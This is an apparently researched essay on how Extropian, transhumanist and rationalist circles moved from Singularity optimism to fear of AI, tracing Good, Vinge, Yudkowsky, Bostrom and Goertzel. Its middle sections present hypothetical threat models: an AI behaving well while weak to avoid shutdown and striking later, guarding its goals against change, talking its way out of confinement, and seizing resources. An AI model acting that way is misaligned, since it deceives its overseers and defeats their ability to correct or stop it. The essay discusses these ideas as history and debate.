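# From hope to fear of advanced AI: how the mood of futurist communities and the public changed, and what it did to the debate

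## The early optimism about the Singularity, and what it would mean for fear to displace it

Futurists of the 1990s used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. People who expected to live to see it began finding one another in the late 1980s, first through small magazines and then on e-mail lists. Most were transhumanists, who held that humans should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. They generally looked forward to machines smarter than themselves, and a few wanted them built as soon as possible. By the 2010s the best-known groups descended from these circles were warning that such machines could end humanity.

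"Futurist communities" here covers the Extropians (a libertarian group around the philosopher Max More), other transhumanists and Singularity enthusiasts, and later the rationalists (an online movement devoted to better reasoning). These groups shared many members and read many of the same things. Their early texts are less optimistic than their reputation suggests, which bears on whether the communities moved from hope to fear, as the usual short history has it.

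### Good's proviso and Vinge's essay

Worry about advanced AI is older than the futurist communities. In the lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the computer scientist Yorick Wilks traces it to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that a thinking machine might outthink us, and that even if we could still switch it off, we should feel "greatly humbled".

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) pointed out that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" and leave the problems of science to machines. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965) gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.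 He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Humans would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

According to Gizmodo, people who quote that passage usually drop the proviso. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He believed this even though he also thought the machine might not obey.

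Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, made a similar argument in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Superhuman intelligence might come from AI, but computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain itself. In each case, the new intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale. Vinge compared this to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can run "what if" experiments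 in their heads thousands of times faster.

Vinge then considered ways to prevent the Singularity or make it safe, and trusted none of them. He argued that laws against the research would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a ban only hands that advantage to someone else. Confinement would also fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk or trick its way out. Built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the unrestricted ones. He concluded that the post-human era might be "pretty bad". Extinction was one possibility, and he thought there might be scarier ones, such as minds much like ours serving as components inside larger minds.

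The same essay is also hopeful. Vinge imagined a universe of "benevolent gods" and joked that he might like to become one. In the version titled *Technological Singularity*, he described the best outcome anyone could ask for, in which humans become their own successors, those who stay unaltered are treated kindly, and people live as long as the universe lasts. He saw a problem even with this outcome, because a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing and may end up with little sympathy for the person it used to be. He called himself a technological optimist but said he would rather watch all this from a thousand years away than from twenty. The essay's full title, *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, suggests danger, and a reader could come away from the essay either hopeful or afraid.

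### Optimism as a principle

The Extropians took the optimistic view and wrote it into their creed. Their movement started small, and the first issue of its magazine, in 1988, ran to 50 copies, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (*The Extropian Creed*). An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. When the list moved to a new server in July 1996, Max More posted the group's principles for newer subscribers.

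More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, set out five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. By Dynamic Optimism he meant positive expectations that lead to action. He distinguished it from faith that God, the state or extraterrestrials would fix things, which he thought made people passive. Living well, he wrote, required "dismissing gloom, defeatism, and ingrained cultural negativism". He wanted members to acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking. He mentioned the Singularity only as something that some Extropians expected. He wrote that profound technological innovation "excites rather than frightens us", but he also favoured "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies, which is in slight tension with his call, in the same passage, to surge ahead.

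The Extropians' rule of optimism makes their archive hard to use as evidence of how members felt. A member who felt dread had some reason to keep quiet about it or to describe it as a challenge, so the surviving messages are cheerful partly because of the norm and partly because of what people privately expected. If the norm later weakened, more fear would appear in print even if no one had become more afraid.

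The group also did not agree on what it was optimistic about. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds three partly conflicting pictures of the posthuman future in mainly American sources from the 1960s onward. One rests on the unlimited liberty of the technologically enhanced individual, another on the ordering power of markets, and the third on the rational pursuit of everyone's interests over the long term. On the Extropians' list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks of September 1998 trying to establish what the Singularity was, with Vinge taking part. The economist Robin Hanson questioned why faster processors should now bring an explosion, since growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on growth.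 Vinge replied with a list of scenarios ranked by likelihood. He put a very sudden transition first and no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never master the complexity of large software. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. The fifteen posts in the surviving selection from this debate are nearly all about speed and predictability, with very little about whether the outcome would be good.

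### Why speed seemed safe

One subscriber, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, treated the question of speed as a practical one. On 18 November 1996 he told the list about two new web pages in a message headed *Sites*. He wrote that one of them included the "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996).

Another subscriber soon asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: Singularity-worship* that most goals are justified by other goals. You cross the room to get a tissue, and you want the tissue to stop an itch. In humans, the chain ends in drives that came from evolution and have no further justification. A mind that questioned all its goals would notice this and look for one that justified itself. Yudkowsky thought that such a goal, if it existed, would hold for every observer. Superintelligences, minds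 far above the best human ones, would find it and act on it, so they would be ethical and would not kill us. He acknowledged that the weak step was whether discovering this goal could override the goals the machine began with. He also wrote that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he saw no ethical objection to the machines using us as raw material.

Two years later he was less confident but just as enthusiastic. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) still expected superintelligences to be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out the possibility that they would take humanity apart for the sake of efficiency. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself and the whole human race. He reasoned that all earlier generations had died and humanity would die sooner or later, so it might as well die giving birth to something greater. He wrote that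 his dedication stayed much the same whether he put the probabilities of the dark outcomes at 0% or at 90%.

This message matters for measuring the mood of the period. If a pollster had asked Yudkowsky in 1998 whether AI might kill everyone, his answer would have classed him as a pessimist, but he would also have said that work on AI should continue, and quickly.

A year later, Yudkowsky (1999) made the fullest case for haste in *The Plan to Singularity*. He proposed to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out dumber than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time for the next redesign. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would soon yield weapons able to wipe out all life on Earth. In his view, these weapons would lack the built-in limits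 of nuclear weapons, which had kept the Cold War from turning into open war.

To set the deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, and uploading, the transfer of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. That put AI ten years behind nanotechnology, but it was cheap to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate, so a determined effort might close the gap. Uploading was thirty years behind and harder to accelerate, so he ruled it out as a way of winning the race.

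He also sketched the decision rule behind this reasoning. Each action A changes the probability of every possible future F, and the value of the action is the sum of those futures' values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A) = Σ P(F | A) × V(F)

In his illustration, one action leads to nanotechnological war with probability 30% and to a Singularity with probability 50%, while an alternative leads to war with probability 20% and to a Singularity with probability 45%. If a Singularity counts as +1, war as −1 and everything else as 0, the first action scores 0.20 and the alternative 0.25, so the more cautious course wins. The rule itself therefore does not favour haste. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. Almost any Singularity would be better than that, and he wrote that we could not afford to be "picky, at all"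 about which kind we got.

Speed was the safer choice only if nanotechnological war was close and superintelligent machines were a better bet than that war. The year 2010 passed without nanotechnological weapons. Yudkowsky himself gave up the easy confidence in ethical machines within a few years, and on his website he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". For someone who expects a superintelligence to be lethal by default, racing to build it replaces one risk of extinction with another.

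In the plan, Yudkowsky also expected a large part of the population to react badly to the Singularity, some from moral conviction and some from watching *Star Trek*. He hoped to win over Silicon Valley donors and programmers first, while politicians paid no attention and there were "no fad television programs about the Singularity". He thought the project should be ready to move abroad or go underground if governments tried to regulate AI. He wanted readers to learn what was exciting about the subject before they reached the long discussion of its apparent drawbacks, but he thought it unethical to use their excitement to persuade them that there were no risks.

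### Joy's warning and the replies to it

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* magazine, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil was probably the best-known optimist in the field, and Joy took his forecast just as seriously as he did but was alarmed by it.

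Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper column from that October, called Joy's piece a "controversial cover story" and summed up the choice as *Star Trek* or *Terminator*. Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up development of the most dangerous of these technologies. The organised Extropians rejected it at once. More (2000), in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, called relinquishment unethical because it would shift power into dangerous hands and make those who held back complicit in death. In a longer rebuttal, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), he complained that Joy had ignored people who had already thought hard about these questions. Kurzweil (2000) answered that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. He added that Joy's warnings were not entirely new and had attracted so much attention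 because of his standing.

Ordinary subscribers' reactions varied more. Clements, in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (2000), had read Joy's essay and expected it to be a watershed. A subscriber who had not yet read it observed in *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that some Extropians agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that being replaced by our machine "children" would be no more tragic than being replaced by biological ones. To people who held that view, Joy's prediction of human extinction was not a warning. In *Re: Bill Joy again* (2001), Yudkowsky, writing from the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit founded in 2000 to carry out his plan, said the threats were "more or less real" and the proposed remedies unworkable. Much of the quarrel was over what to do about a danger that both sides recognized.

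### Kurzweil's forecast and the three schools

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the hopeful version to a mass readership. He extrapolated from exponential trends in computing and other technologies. As MIT Libraries (2011) summarise it, he expected the twenty-first century to see about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate, with scientists finishing the reverse-engineering of the human brain by 2029 and the Singularity coming in 2045. He keeps to that date in his 2024 sequel, according to The New Republic's *The Prophet*. The Los Angeles Times, in *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, quoted his promise of a "radical upgrading of our bodies' physical and mental systems".

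Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is less well supported than its precision suggests. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, points out that he ties it to the moment when new hardware is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. It is unclear why the upheaval would not come sooner, since the advances he predicts for the early 2030s sound disruptive enough to cause it. Kurzweil also addressed the dangers, giving a whole chapter to the "deeply intertwined promise and peril" of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI.

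By this time people were using "Singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky's *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) separated them into schools and gave a core claim and a stronger claim for each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict with fair precision when AI and other technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
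| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Only a mind as clever as a superhuman one could predict what it will do | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so superintelligence arrives very quickly | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

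The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable and assuming that progress will keep to a human pace after machines have taken it over.

The schools also encourage different moods. Smooth progress leaves people time to adapt and correct mistakes, while in a sudden explosion nearly everything depends on the first machine, and there may be no second try. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) saw many reasons for hope if the transition took years, but found it very difficult to be optimistic if it took less than about a hundred hours. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe. Some of what looks like a later loss of hope may therefore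 come from people picturing a sudden explosion instead of smooth progress.

### What displacement could mean

"Fear displaced optimism" can be true in at least three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

Fear could have displaced hope in at least three ways. People may have changed their beliefs, so that someone who expected a good outcome in 1996 later expected a bad one. A historian could show this only by following individuals through their dated writings or through repeated surveys of the same respondents. Attention and money may have moved instead, with donors, institutes and reporters turning from life extension to catastrophe while the communities' members kept roughly the same views. That would show up in budgets and headlines. Or the membership may have changed. If 200 worried newcomers join a mailing list of 80 hopeful and 20 worried people, the hopeful share falls from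 80% to about 27% without anyone changing their mind.

These processes can reinforce one another, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. An influential convert can draw in worried newcomers, who can bring donors.

As fear grew, hope may have shrunk, which would be displacement in the strict sense. Alternatively, the community may have split into hopeful and fearful groups, or people may have kept expecting wonders while taking disaster more seriously. A single scale from pessimism to optimism can hide the difference. If the average answer falls from 8 out of 10 to 5, everybody may have moved to 5, or half may have stayed at 8 while the other half fell to 2. Or many respondents may expect either paradise or extinction and pick the middle because the scale has no option for that view. Telling these apart requires the spread of the answers as well as the average, and separate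 questions about hope and fear.

The early record gives some reason to take the last possibility seriously. Good held both hope and fear in 1959, as did Yudkowsky in 1998 and Vinge in 1993. In 1999, Yudkowsky's main argument for building AI faster was the prospect of human extinction. That argument could reverse without the communities becoming more frightened overall, if AI itself became the technology they feared most.

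## The case that futurists were persuaded by arguments

One explanation for the growth of fear is that people thought harder about superintelligence and found it more dangerous than they had assumed. On this view, the enthusiasts of the 1990s had made a mistake, and some of them noticed it, explained it to others and convinced many of them. Temperament, money and the mood of the press would then have had little to do with the change.

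Yudkowsky is the best evidence that arguments persuaded futurists. He went from wanting the Singularity as fast as possible to thinking that his own plan would have killed everyone, and he left dated texts from before and after. He was hardly following a fashion, since he changed his mind around 2002, when only a handful of people took superintelligence seriously.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

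Yudkowsky told the story in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he traced his optimism to his childhood. His father liked to say that today's regulators would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. At nine, Yudkowsky read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to the forecasts of famine and exhausted resources that were common in the 1960s and 1970s. He came to see scientists and engineers as opposed by the sort of people who had once resisted vaccination and anaesthetics. Anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits sounded to him like someone who wanted to regulate it out of existence.

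Yudkowsky's optimism first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about molecular nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts were saying that defence against it would be easy, and some talked of unbreakable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. By the end of the argument he had realised that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He remained as keen as ever to build AI quickly, and in his 1999 plan he gave this danger as the reason to hurry.

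He also still trusted superintelligent machines to be ethical. As he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he protected this belief with an argument he liked to call formal. If life had no meaning, nothing he did would matter, so he could plan entirely for the case in which it had one. He later realized he had wrongly assumed that an argument could prove whatever is right to every possible mind.

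Yudkowsky proposed Friendly AI, his name for AI that stays benevolent as it improves itself, as a kind of insurance. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it by behaviour that benefits humans and does not harm them, and he wanted that behaviour to last even if the machine far surpassed human intelligence. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that relied on the machine staying limited or believing something false. He wrote that failure could be arbitrarily bad and that the future of humanity was at stake. In one of his examples, a machine asked to settle a famous problem in mathematics converts the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process.

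Yudkowsky described the danger in June 2001, but he presented the solar system example as an objection a sceptic might raise, and his answer was optimistic. He argued that everyone who hears the story knows at once that the machine has behaved badly, and that an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement would reach it too. He told his readers not to give up hope too early.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky described the Friendly AI of 2001 as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This let him concede a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without having to rethink the whole scheme. He dropped the idea of a vast open-source project, but he still meant to start programming as soon as the Singularity Institute had the money, and he still repeated the usual arguments against relinquishment.

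The idea of an optimization process finally persuaded Eliezer Yudkowsky, as he explained in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, two very different things that both produce intricate results. Then, for a science fiction story, he imagined a device that was neither a mind nor evolution and simply forced certain outcomes to happen. Comparing the three, he saw that each restricts the future to a narrow range of possibilities.

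In a machine built on this idea, sensors take in information and a model predicts what would happen after each available action. A utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score, ranks the predictions, and the machine takes the action with the best score. More intelligence improves the predictions and widens the choice of actions, but it doesn't change the utility function. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine could be given any utility function and would steer the world towards the outcomes that function scored highest. When he reconsidered his 1997 design, he decided that it would have killed everyone and achieved nothing worthwhile, because it would have turned everything within reach into all-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

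Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002. Until then he had thought the Singularity "invulnerable", believing that if humanity survived long enough to reach it, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Adding Friendly AI to his plans had not really shaken that feeling. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but does not wear a seat belt. He had also argued that careful developers must hurry in case careless ones got there first. Now he saw that even the most careful project in the field might not be careful enough to prevent disaster.

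Eliezer Yudkowsky decided to stop and say that he did not know how to build a safe AI. This lost him some respect, because people in the field admired researchers who had code to show, or at least claimed to be ready to write some. Around 2003 the Singularity Institute turned from speeding up AI to making it safe, and he later disowned nearly everything he had written before then.

Yudkowsky wrote this account six years afterwards and admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. People who had been there had already corrected him once, and a commenter under one of the posts remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. The account can be checked against at least one earlier document, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), in which he wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than artificial intelligence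 for what he wanted to build. He therefore had the concept by May 2004.

That does not prove the concept caused the fear. The 2008 posts are also lessons in how to admit a mistake, and a man who teaches reasoning is likely to remember reasoning as what changed his mind. Still, he changed it even though doing so went against his own plans and, by his account, lost him some standing. This counts against the view that talk of danger was a bid for respect and money from the start.

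### The argument for disaster by default

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had a short written version of the case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). The paper begins by dismissing robot rebellions as science fiction, and aims to show that an AI could be lethal without malice and without anyone having intended harm. The case has four main parts.

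**Most possible minds do not share human values.** A mind could be built in an enormous number of ways, and few of the resulting minds would care about people. A mind that didn't care about people could have other uses for the energy and materials they need. It might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for purposes other than keeping us alive, in which case we would probably not survive. It would also have a reason to behave well while it was weak, since being switched off would stop it from achieving its goals. Good behaviour in early tests would therefore be poor evidence of safety.

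**Human values are complicated and hard to specify.** People cannot list everything they care about, so a goal that sounds right may leave out something vital. Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from a dispute with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, which he recounted in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard had suggested that machines could learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might satisfy the measure with countless molecular smiley faces. Hibbard thought this absurd, because a system that recognised expressions better than any human would not mistake a microscopic drawing for a happy person, and he accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". Hibbard had a point about the crude version of his proposal, but it remains an open question whether a machine that can recognise happiness will also pursue the kind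 its makers had in mind.

**Self-improvement may be fast.** Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that better AI can do more AI research, but also that the easy improvements run out. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of the same size, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to ten and progress stops. If each leads to 1.1, the series grows until some outside resource runs short. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected the process to be quick, partly because by the time somebody wrote the right software, there might be enough computers to run many fast copies of it at once. They also suggested that humans are perhaps the dumbest species capable of building a civilization, which would mean that much greater intelligence is possible. If self-improvement is fast, people lose the chance to notice a mistake and fix it.

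**Goals tend to persist.** Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would judge the offer by the values he has now. An AI that could rewrite itself would likewise try to keep its present goals, which is good if those goals are right but very bad if they are slightly wrong.

These claims imply that an AI built without a solution to the problem of its goals will probably be disastrous, even if its builders are kind. But in the paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that it was not their job to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, and they expected a properly designed AI to help eradicate disease and avert nuclear war. They thought and hoped that the first self-improving AI might shape civilizations far larger than one planet. People who believed all this in 2010 still held most of the hopes of 1996, but thought that fulfilling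 them depended on solving the problem of an AI's goals.

### Why safety came to outweigh speed

Someone could accept all of that and still be in a hurry, because more people die with every day of delay. In the 1990s, that had been one of the main reasons to want the Singularity soon. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the argument that made the same concern a reason not to hurry.

In 2002 he had defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A plague that killed most of humanity would not count if the survivors could eventually rebuild, but a society living on for ever at a small fraction of what it could have become would. The definition only makes sense to someone who thinks the potential is large, and transhumanists thought it was immense.

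Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to say how immense. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each of them, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

Each century of delay in colonising the supercluster therefore loses something like 10³⁸ human lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. If we count only biological people, and assume ten billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second. The exact figures are unreliable, but Bostrom's argument only required them to be huge.

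Bostrom argued that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, even though figures like these seem to call for the greatest possible haste. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years and anything we do now could delay colonisation by decades at most, whereas extinction would prevent it entirely.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangerous period, and that if it does, it will flourish for a billion equally valuable years. The expected value is 0.80 × 1,000,000,000, or 800 million good years. Now suppose a century of extra safety work raises the chance to 81% but delays the good years by a century. The expected value becomes 0.81 × 999,999,900, or just under 810 million. The extra percentage point adds 10 million expected years, and the delay subtracts 81. The delay would have to last about 12 million years to cancel the gain. Bostrom summed up the lesson in the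 maxim "Minimize existential risk!" and estimated that one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Bostrom's argument persuaded people who already thought like Yudkowsky, probably because it used the same kind of calculation, with the same enormous potential gain. In 1999 Yudkowsky had counted every Singularity as a success and every nanotechnological war as a failure, so he had hurried towards the Singularity. For anyone who suspected that some Singularities would be fatal, the size of the potential gain became a reason for caution, because a fatal one would forfeit it. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on his *Bayesian Investor* blog, called Bostrom's paper good and accepted that philanthropy ought to go mainly towards preventing extinction. He saw one possible objection, that other intelligent life might already occupy most of the universe, but found no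 plausible argument for thinking so.

However, the conclusion ranks safety above speed as an aim but does not establish which course is safer. If waiting exposes humanity to some other lethal technology, as Yudkowsky feared in 1999, the maxim supports moving quickly.

It also depends on counting people who do not exist yet, and Bostrom discussed what follows if we do not count them. On a "person-affecting" view, our duties are mainly to people who are alive now or will be born anyway, and extinction is bad because of what it does to them. Suppose that superintelligence would end ageing, and that about 1% of the people now alive die each year while they wait for it. A year's delay then deprives 1% of them of a very long life. One extra percentage point of extinction risk does the same, on average. On these assumptions, a one-point cut in risk justifies a delay of about one year, compared with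 12 million years in the earlier calculation. Bostrom gave no such figure, but he said that a person with this view would have to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe, and that speed would matter a great deal to her. Two people with the same estimate of the danger from AI can therefore differ by a factor of millions on how long to wait.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel knew the argument as well as anyone outside the Singularity Institute. He was building AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work a human can do) through OpenCog, an open-source project that the Institute had helped to fund in 2008. For a time he also held the title of director of research at the Institute. People influenced by the Institute filled the comments on his blog with warnings that he was about to kill everybody, and in October 2010 he wrote a reply.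 The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published it.

The Institute's central claim was that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He called this the "Scary Idea" and said he had never found a clear argument for it, so he assembled one himself from four premises. He granted that "the line of argument makes sense, if you accept the premises", but he mostly did not accept them.

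| Premise, as Goertzel put it | His answer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence might bring empathy with it |
| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them | Doubtful, because human values have changed throughout history and are fairly robust |
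| A "hard takeoff", in which an AGI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, is fairly likely and humans could not stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and the road there will be gradual |
| A hard takeoff from any AGI without a provably Friendly design would very probably end badly for humans | Nobody knows the probability, and experiments with early AGI systems are the way to find out |

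Most of the disagreement is about how likely each step in the argument is. Suppose a reader sees a 90% chance that takeoff will be too fast to correct, a 90% chance that the builders will have missed something important if that happens, and a 90% chance that the mistake will be fatal. The chance of disaster by this route is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. A reader who puts each step at 40% gets about 6%. Neither has made an error of logic, but the first will think OpenCog is monstrous and the second will think it is a risk worth taking.

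Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine relies on our current physics, which may change, and on an exact definition of "friendly", which nobody has. He preferred to build simple systems such as artificial toddlers, study how they behave, and use that knowledge to decide what to do next, possibly pausing. He worried more about nasty people with early AGI than about a runaway machine. He also made an argument close to the person-affecting case for speed. People were dying every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and he told his critics that holding it back over speculative fears was "killing my grandma".

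Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, debated Goertzel in early 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with a long list of points they agreed on, including that AGI would probably come this century, that it could destroy humanity, and that if done wisely it might be the best thing that ever happened to us. Goertzel then described a 2010 exchange with Anna Salamon of the Institute. As he remembered it, she said that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, and she supported this with the point about random minds. When he answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, she retreated to the claim that the risk was at least above zero. He had had the same argument with several of her colleagues, and he asked the Institute to prove the claim, drop it, or admit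 that it was an intuition.

Muehlhauser said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, but conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he believed after trying to formalise them.

This concession makes it harder to show that arguments persuaded futurists. Some of the staff were close to certain of a conclusion whose full argument existed only in scattered blog posts and conversations. Informal arguments can persuade people, and often should, but it is harder to show that an argument changed someone's mind when nobody can point to it.

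Goertzel's reply about random minds refutes an argument that the Institute's supporters used too freely, but it doesn't answer the smiley-face example, in which a builder tried to give the machine human values and failed. Someone who raises an AGI in a caring way might fail too.

### *Superintelligence* and the 2025 book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the systematic treatment that Muehlhauser had been hoping for. It gave names to several pieces of the older argument. The "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. "Instrumental convergence" is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to want some of the same intermediate things, such as resources and the preservation of those final goals. An AI makes a "treacherous turn" when it cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong.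 A "perverse instantiation" occurs when an AI fulfils an instruction in a way its makers would hate. For example, an AI told to make us smile paralyses our faces into grins, and if we forbid it to touch our facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

In a long review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) admired the writing but thought the case was no stronger than before. He complained that Bostrom carefully showed terrible outcomes to be possible and then wrote as if they were likely. Bostrom devotes a chapter to whether doom is the default outcome, but none to whether utopia is. Goertzel summarized that chapter's answer as saying that we can't rule doom out. He noted that nobody worries about their head reassembling itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, although thermodynamics allows it "in principle".

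Some of Goertzel's other objections go deeper. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mistaken one design, a machine that maximises a score, for AI in general. People's goals shift, and no fixed score governs what they do. He also doubted that powerful machines would keep their goals. In a contest between AIs, one that was free to build successors quite unlike itself might beat one that preserved its own goals. This is a fair challenge to the Gandhi example, but it is less reassuring than Goertzel seemed to think, because the winner might not care about humans either.

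Goertzel was criticising a book that hedged its claims. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares gave their book an unhedged title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Little, Brown published it on 16 September 2025, according to the wiki entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his co-authors had declined to forecast how things would go, but fifteen years later he was predicting disaster unless nobody built the technology. Someone who believes the persuasion account will say that he had looked for a solution all that time without finding one. Goertzel, who had watched him since the 1990s, remembered him as "more excited than frightened" at first, and then as increasingly impressed by how hard the problem was.

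In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), who teaches at the University of Tunis, attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book together with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superhuman AI arrives within two years. He summarised Yudkowsky and Soares as holding that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity, and said they offered philosophical argument and thought experiments in place of evidence. He found no sign of an intelligence explosion in the record. No system had improved itself for more than a cycle or two before levelling off, he wrote, and people had made every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. By his figures, annual research spending had risen from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

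The test scores prove little, because MMLU stops at 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach the top. The absence of an intelligence explosion so far is better evidence, but mostly about when one might happen. Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected a runaway process only once machines could do AI research at least as well as people. El Louadi's record also stops in November 2025 and is already dated, especially on how much of the research people still do themselves. His stronger point is that alarm about the distant future can draw attention away from lost jobs and concentrated power, but this is an objection to the alarm's effects and would hold even if the argument behind the alarm were sound.

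### Readers who stayed hopeful

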